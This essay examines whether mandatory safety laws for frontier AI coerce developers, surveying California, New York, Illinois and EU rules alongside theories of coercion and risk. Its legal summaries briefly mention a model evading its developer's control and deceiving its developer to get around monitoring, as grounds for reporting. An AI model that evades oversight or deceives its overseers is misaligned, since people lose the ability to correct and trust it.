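# The coercion objection to mandatory safety rules for frontier AI

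## What safety rules ask of frontier AI developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A small number of companies build these models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies have had legal safety duties in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Depending on the jurisdiction, a developer must publish how it manages the most severe risks, report serious incidents, hire an auditor or test its models.

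Some opponents of binding safety rules say the rules coerce developers rather than protect the public. A government can threaten to fine a company that has injured nobody unless it opens its files or changes its conduct, and these opponents argue that a forecast of harm does not justify the threat. They say developers can take precautions voluntarily, and courts can make them pay for any damage they do.

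Supporters of the rules reply that nobody can hold a company to a voluntary promise once the company decides to drop it. They add that developers impose risks on people who never agreed to bear them. The California legislature wrote something close to the first point into SB 53. In the findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety policies voluntarily, but said that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's legislators adopted nearly the same sentence. Neither legislature named a developer or gave an example, so the finding shows what lawmakers believed but does little to prove they were right.

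### Which models, which companies, which risks

The three American statutes define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training and any later training that modifies the model. The European Union uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth as high. The EU uses computing power only as a proxy for capability, and a model also qualifies if its impact equals that of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's published questions and answers. The Commission adds that a handful of companies currently develop models with systemic risk. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the state's definition still fits.

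The American laws also divide frontier developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as above the same threshold in a federal proposal. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties: a short public report with each new model, incident reports, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The main civil-penalty clause in each of the three statutes names only large developers, so smaller developers face no comparable fine for breaching these duties.

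"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
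- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that is already publicly available in much the same form does not count, nor do lawful federal government activities or a fall in a company's share price. The three statutes therefore do not cover bias, lost jobs or misinformation unless these lead to such an incident. The European definition of systemic risk, given in an annotated edition of *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, is much wider and includes a model's effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

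### Kinds of rule, from promise to shutdown

The least demanding arrangement is a voluntary promise. A company says it will test its models or hold back a dangerous one, as leading developers told governments in 2023 and 2024, but no statute requires it to make or keep the promise. Many developers have gone further and written a safety framework, a policy that specifies which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

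Disclosure rules require a company to describe its conduct but leave most of that conduct up to the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy the model). The list doesn't specify where a threshold must be set or what safeguard must follow. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It may redact trade secrets and security-related material, provided that it describes what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

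SB 53 is more coercive than the word "disclosure" suggests, because it also penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. The company decides what to commit to in the framework, and the state enforces those commitments. The company can later change the framework if it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. No clause requires the new version to be as strict as the old one.

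Incident reporting rules compel a company to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. California allows 15 days from discovery, New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and all three cut this to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, even if it is only property damage. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The reports go to a state office, and the public has no right to see them.

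Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, including the duty to follow its own framework, but no one has to certify that the model is safe.

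Mandatory testing goes further, since the company must run evaluations whether or not its own policy calls for them. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must then assess and mitigate the risks. The American statutes require only summaries of whatever assessments the developer's own framework prescribes.

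Under a prior-approval rule, nobody may train or release a model until an authority permits it. None of the four laws contains such a rule, although two come close in form. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and the section gives the state no ground for rejecting a developer because its model is dangerous. Illinois has a matching clause. A real power to stop a release is still a proposal in the United States. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted one.

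An ordered shutdown applies to a model already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, when *Article 93* of the AI Act came into force, the European Commission has been able to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 101* lists failure to comply with such a request among the grounds for a fine.

This ordering is rough, because a company may mind a yearly visit from auditors more than a test it would have run anyway, and a strict duty backed by a trivial fine may constrain it less than a mild duty backed by a heavy one.

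### The main laws in force or enacted

California's SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, and it adopted California's revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 passed the state senate by 52 to 5 and the house by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and became law on 6 July 2026.

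| Law | Whom it covers | What the developer must do | Who decides whether that is adequate | Maximum penalty | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The developer writes the framework and no authority approves it; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
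| New York, RAISE Act (as amended) | As in California | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours, a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the supervising office's costs | The developer writes the framework; a state office can add reporting rules; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
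| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, but with a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | The developer writes the framework; an outside auditor reports on compliance; the attorney general can sue | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic-risk models | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, with a threshold of 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission; evaluate and adversarially test the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | The European Commission, whose fines the EU Court of Justice can review | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

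The fourth column probably bears more on the question of coercion than the third. In the American states, no official decides whether a framework is good enough. If the attorney general sues, the dispute will mostly be about whether the company published what the statute lists, told the truth and did what it had said it would do. The European Commission, by contrast, can evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious systemic risk, call for further mitigation, as its *Article 93* provides. Developers keep some choice of method, since they can show compliance through a voluntary code of practice or by other adequate means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The same duties apply to systemic-risk models that a provider releases as open source.

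### What the penalties amount to

For a developer with an annual turnover of 20 billion (treating dollars and euros as equal), a 3% fine would be 600 million, or about 11 days of turnover. A penalty capped at one million would be at most 0.005% of annual turnover, or about 26 minutes' worth.

The American caps apply per violation, so penalties can add up, but California would have to win the maximum 600 times to match that one European fine. New York or Illinois, which can seek up to three million for each violation after the first, would have to win it about 200 times. The gap is much narrower for a company with a turnover of 500 million, where the European 3% is 15 million and California's one-million cap is 0.2% of turnover. Because the state caps are fixed amounts, they are smallest relative to turnover for the largest developers.

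All of these figures are maximums. The American statutes tie the amount to the severity of the violation. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, give it a hearing before imposing a fine, and keep the fine proportionate. A lawsuit by an attorney general or a published audit that lists failures could also put pressure on a company by driving away customers. Even so, "mandatory" covers very different degrees of pressure, from a small developer's transparency report with no civil fine behind it to a recall request backed by a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so the coercion objection may be much weaker against the report than against the recall power.

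### No general federal statute

All three American laws are state laws. Sources up to the start of December 2026 show no general federal statute on frontier AI safety in force in the United States. The nearest candidate in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what shape Congress's work on AI would take, and that the states might move faster.

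## When a legal requirement counts as coercion

Written out in steps, the coercion objection looks like this:

1. With a safety rule, the state gets developers to act by threatening them with a penalty.
2. Getting someone to act by threatening a penalty is coercion.
3. Coercion is wrong unless the people coerced have consented to it or it prevents a wrong to others.
4. Safety rules for frontier AI meet neither condition.
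5. So safety rules for frontier AI are wrong.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "coercion" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Most of the difficulty is that philosophers define the word differently. Some definitions make nearly every law coercive, while others imply that a just law never is, so someone can easily use one definition for premise 2 and unintentionally switch to another for premise 3. Premise 4 depends instead on whether building frontier models wrongs the people it puts at risk, and on whether developers would agree to limits that also applied to their rivals.

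### Does the state threaten developers?

Modern discussion of coercion starts with an essay of that name by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a slightly simplified version of his conditions. Applied to California's disclosure rule, they come to this. The state coerces a developer into publishing its safety framework if and only if:

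- the state aims to stop the developer from keeping the framework private;
- the state communicates with the developer about this;
- the message is that the state will respond to secrecy with something, such as a fine, that makes secrecy less attractive than publishing;
- the developer finds the message credible;
- the developer publishes;
- the developer does so partly to make the fine less likely.

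A statute with a credible fine easily meets the conditions about the state's aim and message, but it may not meet the one about the developer's motive. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety policies voluntarily. If a company would have published anyway, for example to reassure customers, then avoiding the fine is not its reason for publishing, and California does not coerce it on Nozick's account. California may still coerce a reluctant competitor through the same statute.

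Kiener writes in *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most theorists share Nozick's view that an attempt at coercion counts as coercion only if it succeeds. Others, such as Grant Lamond, treat coercion as a technique that can fail. Lamond's sense probably suits opponents of safety rules better, since they object to what the state does to companies, whatever the companies' reasons for complying. Besides, a company that published its framework willingly may later follow it only because SB 53 penalises departures.

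The reason the bad consequence would follow also matters. Suppose an insurer tells a developer that it will not cover unaudited companies because it cannot price the risk. This is a warning, because the insurer would refuse cover whether or not the news changed the developer's mind. A legislature, however, attaches a fine to secrecy in order to make secrecy less attractive. *Coercion* (2026), a set of university teaching notes on Nozick's essay, distinguishes warnings from threats in this way, and by that test a statutory fine is a threat.

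Premise 1 is therefore true of rules backed by real penalties, but doubtful for smaller developers' transparency reports, which are not backed by a comparable fine.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Premise 2 is harder to assess than it seems because it depends on what counts as a threat. The usual answer is that a threat would make the recipient worse off and an offer would not. But the Stanford entry points out that a robber and a drug company could both say "your money or your life". To tell the cases apart, we compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is how things would otherwise stand. Someone who keeps her money and gets hurt by a robber is worse off than she would normally be, while a customer who declines to buy a holiday is exactly where he was.

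Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" is ambiguous, because it can refer to what people predict or to what they think others owe them. Nozick showed the difference with a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with the beating the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

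Nozick's rule works well for the slave, but it would be generous to companies. A developer will nearly always prefer a baseline without the regulation, so whenever the predicted and moral baselines diverged, the developer's preference would settle the matter in its favour. Michael Gorr went further than Nozick and let the recipient's preferences decide every case. The Stanford entry objects that a power company would then be coercing a customer whenever it proposed to cut him off for not paying, since he would prefer free electricity.

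Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) defines coercion partly in moral terms. On his account, a proposal is coercive only if the proposer intends to make the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, usually by violating a right, and the recipient has no reasonable choice except to give in. Wertheimer developed this account from American legal reasoning about contracts, plea bargains and consent to searches, where judges must decide whether an agreement made under pressure should stand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he held that the baseline for judging whether someone is worse off depends on what is at issue in the coercion claim.

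Wertheimer's approach explains why an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces an employee, while one who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not. Wertheimer's critics reply, as Kiener reports, that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman even if the order is legitimate. Some of them abandon baselines. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, treats coercion as the use of a large difference in power to limit what another person can do. A state that can seize a company's assets has that kind of power, so on his view premise 2 is true of most enforceable regulation.

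Economists disagree about ordinary regulation in much the same way. Daniel Klein sent a questionnaire to the 659 economists who had signed a 2006 statement in favour of raising the minimum wage, and described the results in Cato Unbound's *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (2007). Ninety-five (14%) replied, and more than half of them said a minimum wage law is not coercive in any significant sense. Klein answered that the law threatens physical aggression against employers who pay less. The results are weak evidence about economists in general, because few replied and all of them had publicly backed the policy. But they do show that educated people can agree on what a law does and still disagree about whether to call it coercive.

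### One rule, three baselines

Suppose a state requires a large developer to publish a safety framework or pay a fine of up to $1 million. Whether this counts as coercion depends on whether the developer would be worse off than at the baseline if it kept its framework private and paid the fine.

One way to judge whether a legal requirement is a threat is to compare a developer's position under it with what the law allowed before. Until 2026, a developer in California could keep its safety framework to itself, or not write one, without owing the state anything. The requirement leaves the developer worse off than that, so by this measure the state is making a threat. This comparison is the simplest to apply and favours the objection most, but it gives special standing to whatever the law happened to be the day before. The first ban on dumping solvents in a river was also a threat by this measure.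 And a company founded in 2028 will never have had the earlier freedom, so it is unclear in what sense the rule makes that company worse off.

The rule can also be judged against what the developer expected. In early 2025, soon after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, a developer might reasonably have predicted that it would never face such a fine. Compared with that prediction, the rule is a threat. By 2027 the same developer will expect a fine for secrecy much as it expects one for not paying tax. If the attorney general then demands the framework, the developer is no worse off than it predicted, and the demand looks more like a reminder than a threat.

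An opponent of the rule can fairly call this a trick, since the developer expects the fine only because of the original threat. The slave example supports the opponent. If regular beatings could set the baseline, a government's threats would stop counting as coercion if it kept them up for long enough. Leaving the statute out of the prediction avoids this problem, but then the comparison is again with the earlier law, which has the difficulties already mentioned.

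On a moral baseline, whether the fine is a threat depends on what the developer is entitled to. If a company is entitled to keep its safety practices private, the fine leaves it worse off than it ought to be, and the state is threatening it. If the company owes an explanation to people whom its model might kill, the fine may not be a threat. But some moral duties, such as the duty to visit a sick friend, are ones that nobody has the right to enforce with a fine. To show that the rule is no threat on this baseline, its defenders must therefore show both that the developer has a duty to disclose and that the state may enforce this duty with a fine of this size.

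Under Wertheimer's other test, a requirement is coercive only if it leaves no reasonable alternative to complying. One of the largest developers could easily pay a single $1 million fine. If it could also tolerate the lawsuit and the bad publicity, it has a reasonable alternative, and the state has pressured it without coercing it. A European fine is harder to absorb because it grows with turnover. A weak penalty can therefore make a rule both less coercive and less effective, because developers can tolerate the consequences of breaking it.

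On a moral baseline, opponents must show that the state is wronging developers before they can call the rule coercive. Calling it coercive then adds nothing to their case, and the exception in premise 3 for preventing wrongs to others is almost never needed, since the state would rarely be coercing anyone in such cases. On a baseline without moral content, premise 2 is easy to establish, but premise 3 then applies to every law with a penalty, and opponents have to defend it at that breadth. The objection looks strongest when its supporters establish coercion in the neutral sense and then rely on the bad reputation the word has in the moral sense.

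### A contract offered and a contract withdrawn

Governments can also influence AI developers through what they buy, without fining anyone. Suppose an agency offers a developer a new contract if it passes an independent safety audit. If the developer refuses, it has no contract, just as before. This is an offer on most baselines. It starts to look like a threat if the agency had been about to sign without an audit, or if the developer was entitled to compete for the work on terms unrelated to the audit.

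Joel Feinberg gives the hardest case for the many people who think that offers can't coerce. A woman's child will die without treatment she cannot afford, and a millionaire offers to pay for it if she has sex with him. He did not make the child ill, and we can assume he has no duty to pay. His proposal gives her an option she lacked and takes none away, so it is an offer by any of the comparisons above. Feinberg still thought it coercive. He argued in *Harm to Self* (1986) that an offer coerces when it rearranges a person's options so that she must comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence.

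Kiener explains that David Zimmerman drew the line more narrowly, counting an offer as coercive only if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from being in a better situation. On this view, an employer who offers a badly paid job while stopping the worker from looking elsewhere is coercing the worker, but the millionaire is not coercing the woman. Someone who agrees with Zimmerman can still think the millionaire behaves appallingly, because he exploits the woman's desperation, and exploitation is wrong whether or not it is also coercion.

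For a frontier developer with many private customers, losing the chance of one government contract is far less serious than losing a child. A small company that would go bankrupt without the contract is closer to Feinberg's case, although bankruptcy is a risk companies ordinarily accept. Zimmerman's condition would apply if the same government also drove away the developer's other customers, leaving it only the audited contract. The agency's offer would then be part of a larger use of power. An official who hints at such measures without any rule behind them raises separate problems.

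In another version of the case, the developer already has a contract, and halfway through it the agency says it will cancel unless the developer accepts an audit. Nozick discussed a similar pair of examples. A drug dealer who tells a stranger that he will supply drugs in return for beating somebody up is making an offer. But if he tells a regular customer that he will now supply the usual drugs only on that condition, Nozick thought he was threatening to withhold them. The teaching notes on Nozick's essay question this, since the dealer could just say that the terms of his offer have changed. A shop that suddenly raises the price of bread may be making its regular customers a bad offer, but it isn't threatening them.

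That reply works when a contract has run out, because an agency that adds an audit at renewal is changing its terms. It is much less convincing in the middle of a contract, when the agency already owes the developer something. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the lawyer and economist Robert Hale gave the example of a man who demands a thousand dollars to do what he has already contracted to do. Hale observed that most people would call this a threat, and he thought this was partly because the man already had a duty to do it. Whether adding an audit mid-contract counts as a threat therefore depends largely on what the contract says about cancellation.

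| Proposal | Compared with the earlier legal position | Compared with what the developer could expect | Compared with its moral entitlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or pay a fine | Threat | Threat when the rule is new; no longer one when developers have come to expect the fine | Threat if the developer may keep the framework private; not a threat if it has a duty to disclose that the state may enforce |
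| Pass an audit and receive a new contract | Offer | Offer, unless the developer was about to get the contract without an audit | Offer, unless the developer is entitled to compete without an audit |
| Accept an audit or lose an existing contract | Threat, unless the contract lets the agency cancel for this reason | Threat if the developer expected the contract to run its course | Threat, unless the agency has good reason to doubt that it is getting what it paid for |

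Whether a requirement is a threat or an offer therefore doesn't depend simply on whether it is backed by a fine or written into a contract. A developer that loses an existing contract for refusing an audit could have a better claim of coercion than one that a state fines for secrecy, even though no statute requires the audit.

### The force behind property and contract

These comparisons all assume that the developer already owns property and can enforce its contracts. Hale asked where those rights come from in a reply to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the state to do little more than prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts and provide a few services, and he believed that people would face very little coercion under such a state.

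Hale argued that protecting property involves much more than preventing violence, because the law also forbids people to use peacefully what they do not own. The owner can lift that prohibition for a price, as when somebody pays five cents for a bag of peanuts. The prohibition matters more to a worker with no property, because he may not eat food that belongs to others, farm their land or use their machines. Unless he can find a way around these restrictions, he must accept some employer's terms or starve. The worker can also put pressure on the employer by threatening to leave. Hale concluded that people's incomes depend on how much power each has to coerce the others, but added that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it".

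Frontier developers depend on the same legal force. A person who copies a company's secret model weights may go to prison, even though the company still has its own copy. A customer who wants to use the model has to pay for access or do without. So the state was already using force in this industry before it passed any safety rule, and much of that force benefited developers. On Hale's account, people who ask the state to leave developers alone are asking it to keep enforcing the rules that developers like.

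This argument weakens one common form of the objection, which holds that safety rules bring coercion into an industry that had been free of it. But it does not show that the rules are justified, and here libertarians have a strong reply. If all law is coercive, they say, a government must justify each law, and the fact that theft laws also rest on force does not justify an AI statute. A ban on murder and a ban on criticising the president both depend on police and prisons, but that does not excuse the ban on criticism. Hale would have to accept this, because he wanted a sense of "coercion" without any moral judgement in it, and calling a law coercive in that sense neither justifies nor condemns it.

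Libertarians can also argue that Hale's definition is too broad. Zwolinski (2026), in *Are Markets Coercive?*, points out that a person's right to their own body has the same structure as a right to property, because the state forbids others to use that body without consent. By Hale's reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who will die without it. Zwolinski proposes accepting a broad, neutral definition and then asking how much each instance matters, given how important the lost option is, what alternatives remain and how directly someone controls the person affected. By these measures, a duty to publish a framework with the trade secrets removed is mild coercion, while an order withdrawing a company's main product from the market is severe.

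Other libertarians would prefer a narrower definition. In an essay on the Mises Institute's website, the economist Murray Rothbard complained that Friedrich Hayek had counted even nagging as coercion, and argued for limiting the word to physical violence and the threat of it. But the police also use violence to remove trespassers, so this definition alone does not separate regulation from property law. Klein objected more specifically that the minimum wage law threatens to *initiate* aggression. Whether the owner or the trespasser starts the aggression depends on who has a right to the land. Likewise, whether the state or the developer starts it depends on whether a company may expose strangers to a serious risk without their permission. Rothbard's definition, which looked purely physical, therefore needs moral entitlements to work.

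### Arbitrary power is a separate complaint

Critics of a safety rule often make three different criticisms together: that it is coercive, that it is unjustified and that it is arbitrary. A law against assault is coercive and plainly justified. A wasteful subsidy to AI companies may be unjustified even though it coerces none of them. An official who orders one company to shut down its model on a hunch acts arbitrarily, even if the hunch turns out to be right.

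Hayek, the economist whom Rothbard was criticising, best explains the complaint about arbitrariness. He thought people are coerced when their actions serve another person's will and purposes instead of their own. In his view, people can plan around the penalty for breaking a general law they know in advance, much as they would plan around a natural obstacle, whereas a particular command makes them do what some official currently wants. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he therefore treated general, known rules as a much smaller threat to freedom than commands, even when the rules carry penalties.

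Hayek's historical examples in *The Constitution of Liberty* include economic regulations. In 1610, he writes, the House of Commons protested to King James I about new royal rules on building in London and a ban on making starch from wheat. The Commons asked for government by "the certain rule of law" and for no punishments except under the common law or statutes that Parliament had approved. They were objecting to regulation by decree, so a starch law passed by Parliament would have met that particular complaint. In the debates that followed, people came to consider an act of government arbitrary if it did not conform to general principles of law already in force. They also wanted statutes to apply only to the future and officials to have little discretion.

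SB 53 does well on this test. Its thresholds are numerical, the legislature passed it before the duties began, and a developer can avoid most of the penalties by following its own published framework. But the law may be less general than it looks. Hayek quotes the eighteenth-century writer William Paley, who thought laws should be made "without foreseeing whom they may affect", and so few companies meet both of SB 53's thresholds that legislators could easily have listed them. New companies can still cross a threshold and old ones can drop below it, which a list of names wouldn't allow. But a threshold that so few companies meet gives less protection against favouritism than a rule that covers thousands of firms.

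The European Commission's power to ask a particular provider to withdraw a particular model is closer to a command, because a developer can't predict from the law's text alone which model the Commission will consider too dangerous. The power is not arbitrary in the way a royal decree was, since the Commission acts under an existing law and a court can review its fines. An opponent who uses Hayek's argument should still worry more about the discretion in the European law than about the mere existence of mandatory rules in California.

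According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Hayek's The Constitution of Liberty* (2016), Hayek wanted the rule of law to limit government wherever coercion might be involved, and other policies to be judged by what best serves the community. By this distinction, if an audit clause in a new government contract is a genuine offer, the government only has to show that it is useful, but if the clause is really a threat, it has to meet the stricter rule-of-law standard.

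A rule can pass Hayek's test and still be bad, so justifying it requires a separate argument. A law that banned everyone from training any AI model would be general, certain and known in advance, but most people who support safety rules would think it indefensible.

### When is coercion wrong?

Premise 3 allows coercion only with the consent of the people coerced or to prevent a wrong to others. The exception for preventing wrongs has a long history. Immanuel Kant held that coercion hinders freedom but that the state may use it to stop someone from hindering the freedom of others. John Stuart Mill also accepted compulsion to protect other people, but not to make someone act for his own good.

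These two exceptions may not be enough. A court can order a witness to testify even though she has wronged nobody and hasn't agreed to do it. Governments tax people without their consent to pay for lighthouses and weather forecasts. Anyone who accepts premise 3 as it stands must either condemn both practices or stretch the meanings of "consent" and "wrong" to cover them. Some libertarians will condemn the taxes, but fewer will want to abolish the power to summon witnesses. That power is a difficult example for the coercion objection because it compels people to disclose information.

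Some people would add a third exception. Cato Unbound's *Strategies of Cooperation* (2007) summarises the economist Edward Glaeser as arguing that well-targeted coercion can increase freedom overall, if freedom means the range of options people have. On that definition, taxing one person to help another reduces the taxpayer's freedom and increases the recipient's. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, who is much more sceptical of regulation, first rejects several arguments that a minimum wage law is not coercive, and only then considers and rejects arguments that the coercion is justified. Opponents of AI safety rules would do well to follow his order, because the second stage is where they have to address the risks.

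It is easier to accept a more modest version of premise 3, that coercion always needs a justification and that more demanding rules need a better one. Hale thought public opinion already works roughly this way, since people ask for special reasons once they have labelled something coercive. The objection then puts the burden of proof on the government instead of proving that safety rules are wrong. That burden is light for requiring a transparency report and heavy for a power to stop a release.

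This change gives opponents a premise that most of their critics accept, even if opponents think they have also lost something by it. Supporters of the rules can no longer reply only that all law is coercive. They will usually say that the rules protect other people from a wrong. But a developer must publish its framework or hire its auditor before its model has hurt anyone, so supporters have to explain how a company can wrong people merely by exposing them to a risk.

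## Risk to third parties as a ground for compulsion

If a frontier model helps somebody release a pathogen, many of the people who die will never have used the model. Few opponents of safety rules deny that the state may stop or punish such an attack, so the dispute is about the stage before an attack, when there is only a risk.

### Mill's harm principle and its limits

Mill's harm principle allows the state to use compulsion to protect other people, but not for a person's own good. In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill says that either damage or "probability of damage" to others can justify interference, so the state doesn't always have to wait for an injury before it acts.

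Mill adds that damage to others doesn't always justify interference. A person who wins a job in open competition disappoints the other candidates, but they have no right to protection from that unless the winner used force or fraud. Similarly, a translation agency that loses its customers to a chatbot has no claim under the harm principle, but a hospital does if a model attacks its computers. The narrow American definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out lost jobs, fits this distinction quite well.

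Mill accepted that governments should take precautions against crime, but he thought this preventive power was much easier to abuse than the power to punish, because almost any legitimate activity could be described as making some crime easier. His concern is serious for general-purpose AI, because a model that can help with nearly any task can also help with nearly any crime. An official could therefore cite crime prevention as a reason for almost any restriction on it.

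Mill's main example was the sale of poisons. He thought the state could ban poison if only murderers bought it, but people also need it for innocent purposes. He would let the state require a warning label, since no buyer could object to knowing that the bottle contains poison. He would also let it require sellers to record who bought poison, how much, and for what stated purpose, which would make a poisoning hard to hide without obstructing ordinary purchases. He rejected requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because this would always make poison more expensive and sometimes make it impossible to get.

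California's requirements that developers publish a safety framework and report incidents are closer to Mill's examples of labelling poison and recording its sale than to requiring a medical certificate to buy it, since they create a record and leave the product on sale. The comparison is limited because a frontier model could do far more harm than a bottle of poison, and Mill doesn't explain how much more interference a much larger harm would justify.

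Mill also thought that restrictions on selling poison infringe the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. Trade affects other people, so in his view society may in principle control how producers work, for example by requiring sanitary precautions or protection for workers in dangerous jobs. He called every restraint an evil in itself, but thought restrictions on trade were wrong only when they failed to achieve their purpose. His argument therefore gives less support to a developer that objects to an audit than to a customer who can no longer buy a useful model.

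### Nozick on risky acts

A libertarian theory of rights should be more favorable to developers. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) sets out such a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, it starts from moral rights that people have before any state exists and that limit what a state may do to them. On this view, the state can't fine a company merely because the public would benefit. But the same rights protect the public from the company, and in chapter 4 Nozick asks what someone may do when an act only might violate another person's rights.

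He first considers letting people do whatever they like provided they compensate their victims, which is roughly what liability after harm does. One problem is that if anybody could assault you as long as they paid afterwards, people would live in fear, including many who were never assaulted and so would never be compensated. Nobody can compensate a victim who has died, either. And a person who acts first and pays later deprives the victim of the chance to bargain for a share of the benefits.

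Requiring everyone's consent in advance would be too strict, though. SuperSummary's study guide to *Anarchy, State and Utopia* explains that Nozick thought very beneficial acts might be permissible without consent if negotiating it would cost more than paying compensation afterwards. This exception helps developers, who can't negotiate with everyone on Earth. It helps them less if the harm would be too large to compensate, and Nozick admitted he had no clear principle for deciding when the benefits are great enough.

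Risk makes the problem harder because every car journey has some chance of killing a pedestrian, so a ban on all risk to others would forbid most of ordinary life. Forbidding only acts whose expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size) exceeds some limit would conflict with the natural-rights tradition. Nozick pointed out that in this tradition even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, and a penny would fall below any sensible limit. He couldn't see a principled way to decide, within that tradition, which probabilities are too high.

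Small risks also add up. Suppose ten developers each create a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe this year, and a theory forbids only risks above 0.5%. Each developer is within the limit, but the public faces a risk of about 2%. Rabinowitz, in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, observes that Nozick's argument relies on our beliefs about when one person may use force against another in simple cases without institutions. Those beliefs are of little use here, because we can't see the danger by looking at any one developer and any one bystander.

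When the state prohibits a risky act, Nozick thought it might owe compensation to the person it stops. His example is someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive, although he might never have had an accident. Those made safer by the ban should compensate him for the disadvantage it causes, perhaps by paying for taxis. But they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on a stranger, or to a manufacturer they stop from using an unusually dangerous process. Almost everybody drives, and a person who can't is seriously handicapped in daily life, whereas dangerous manufacturing processes don't have that role in most people's lives.

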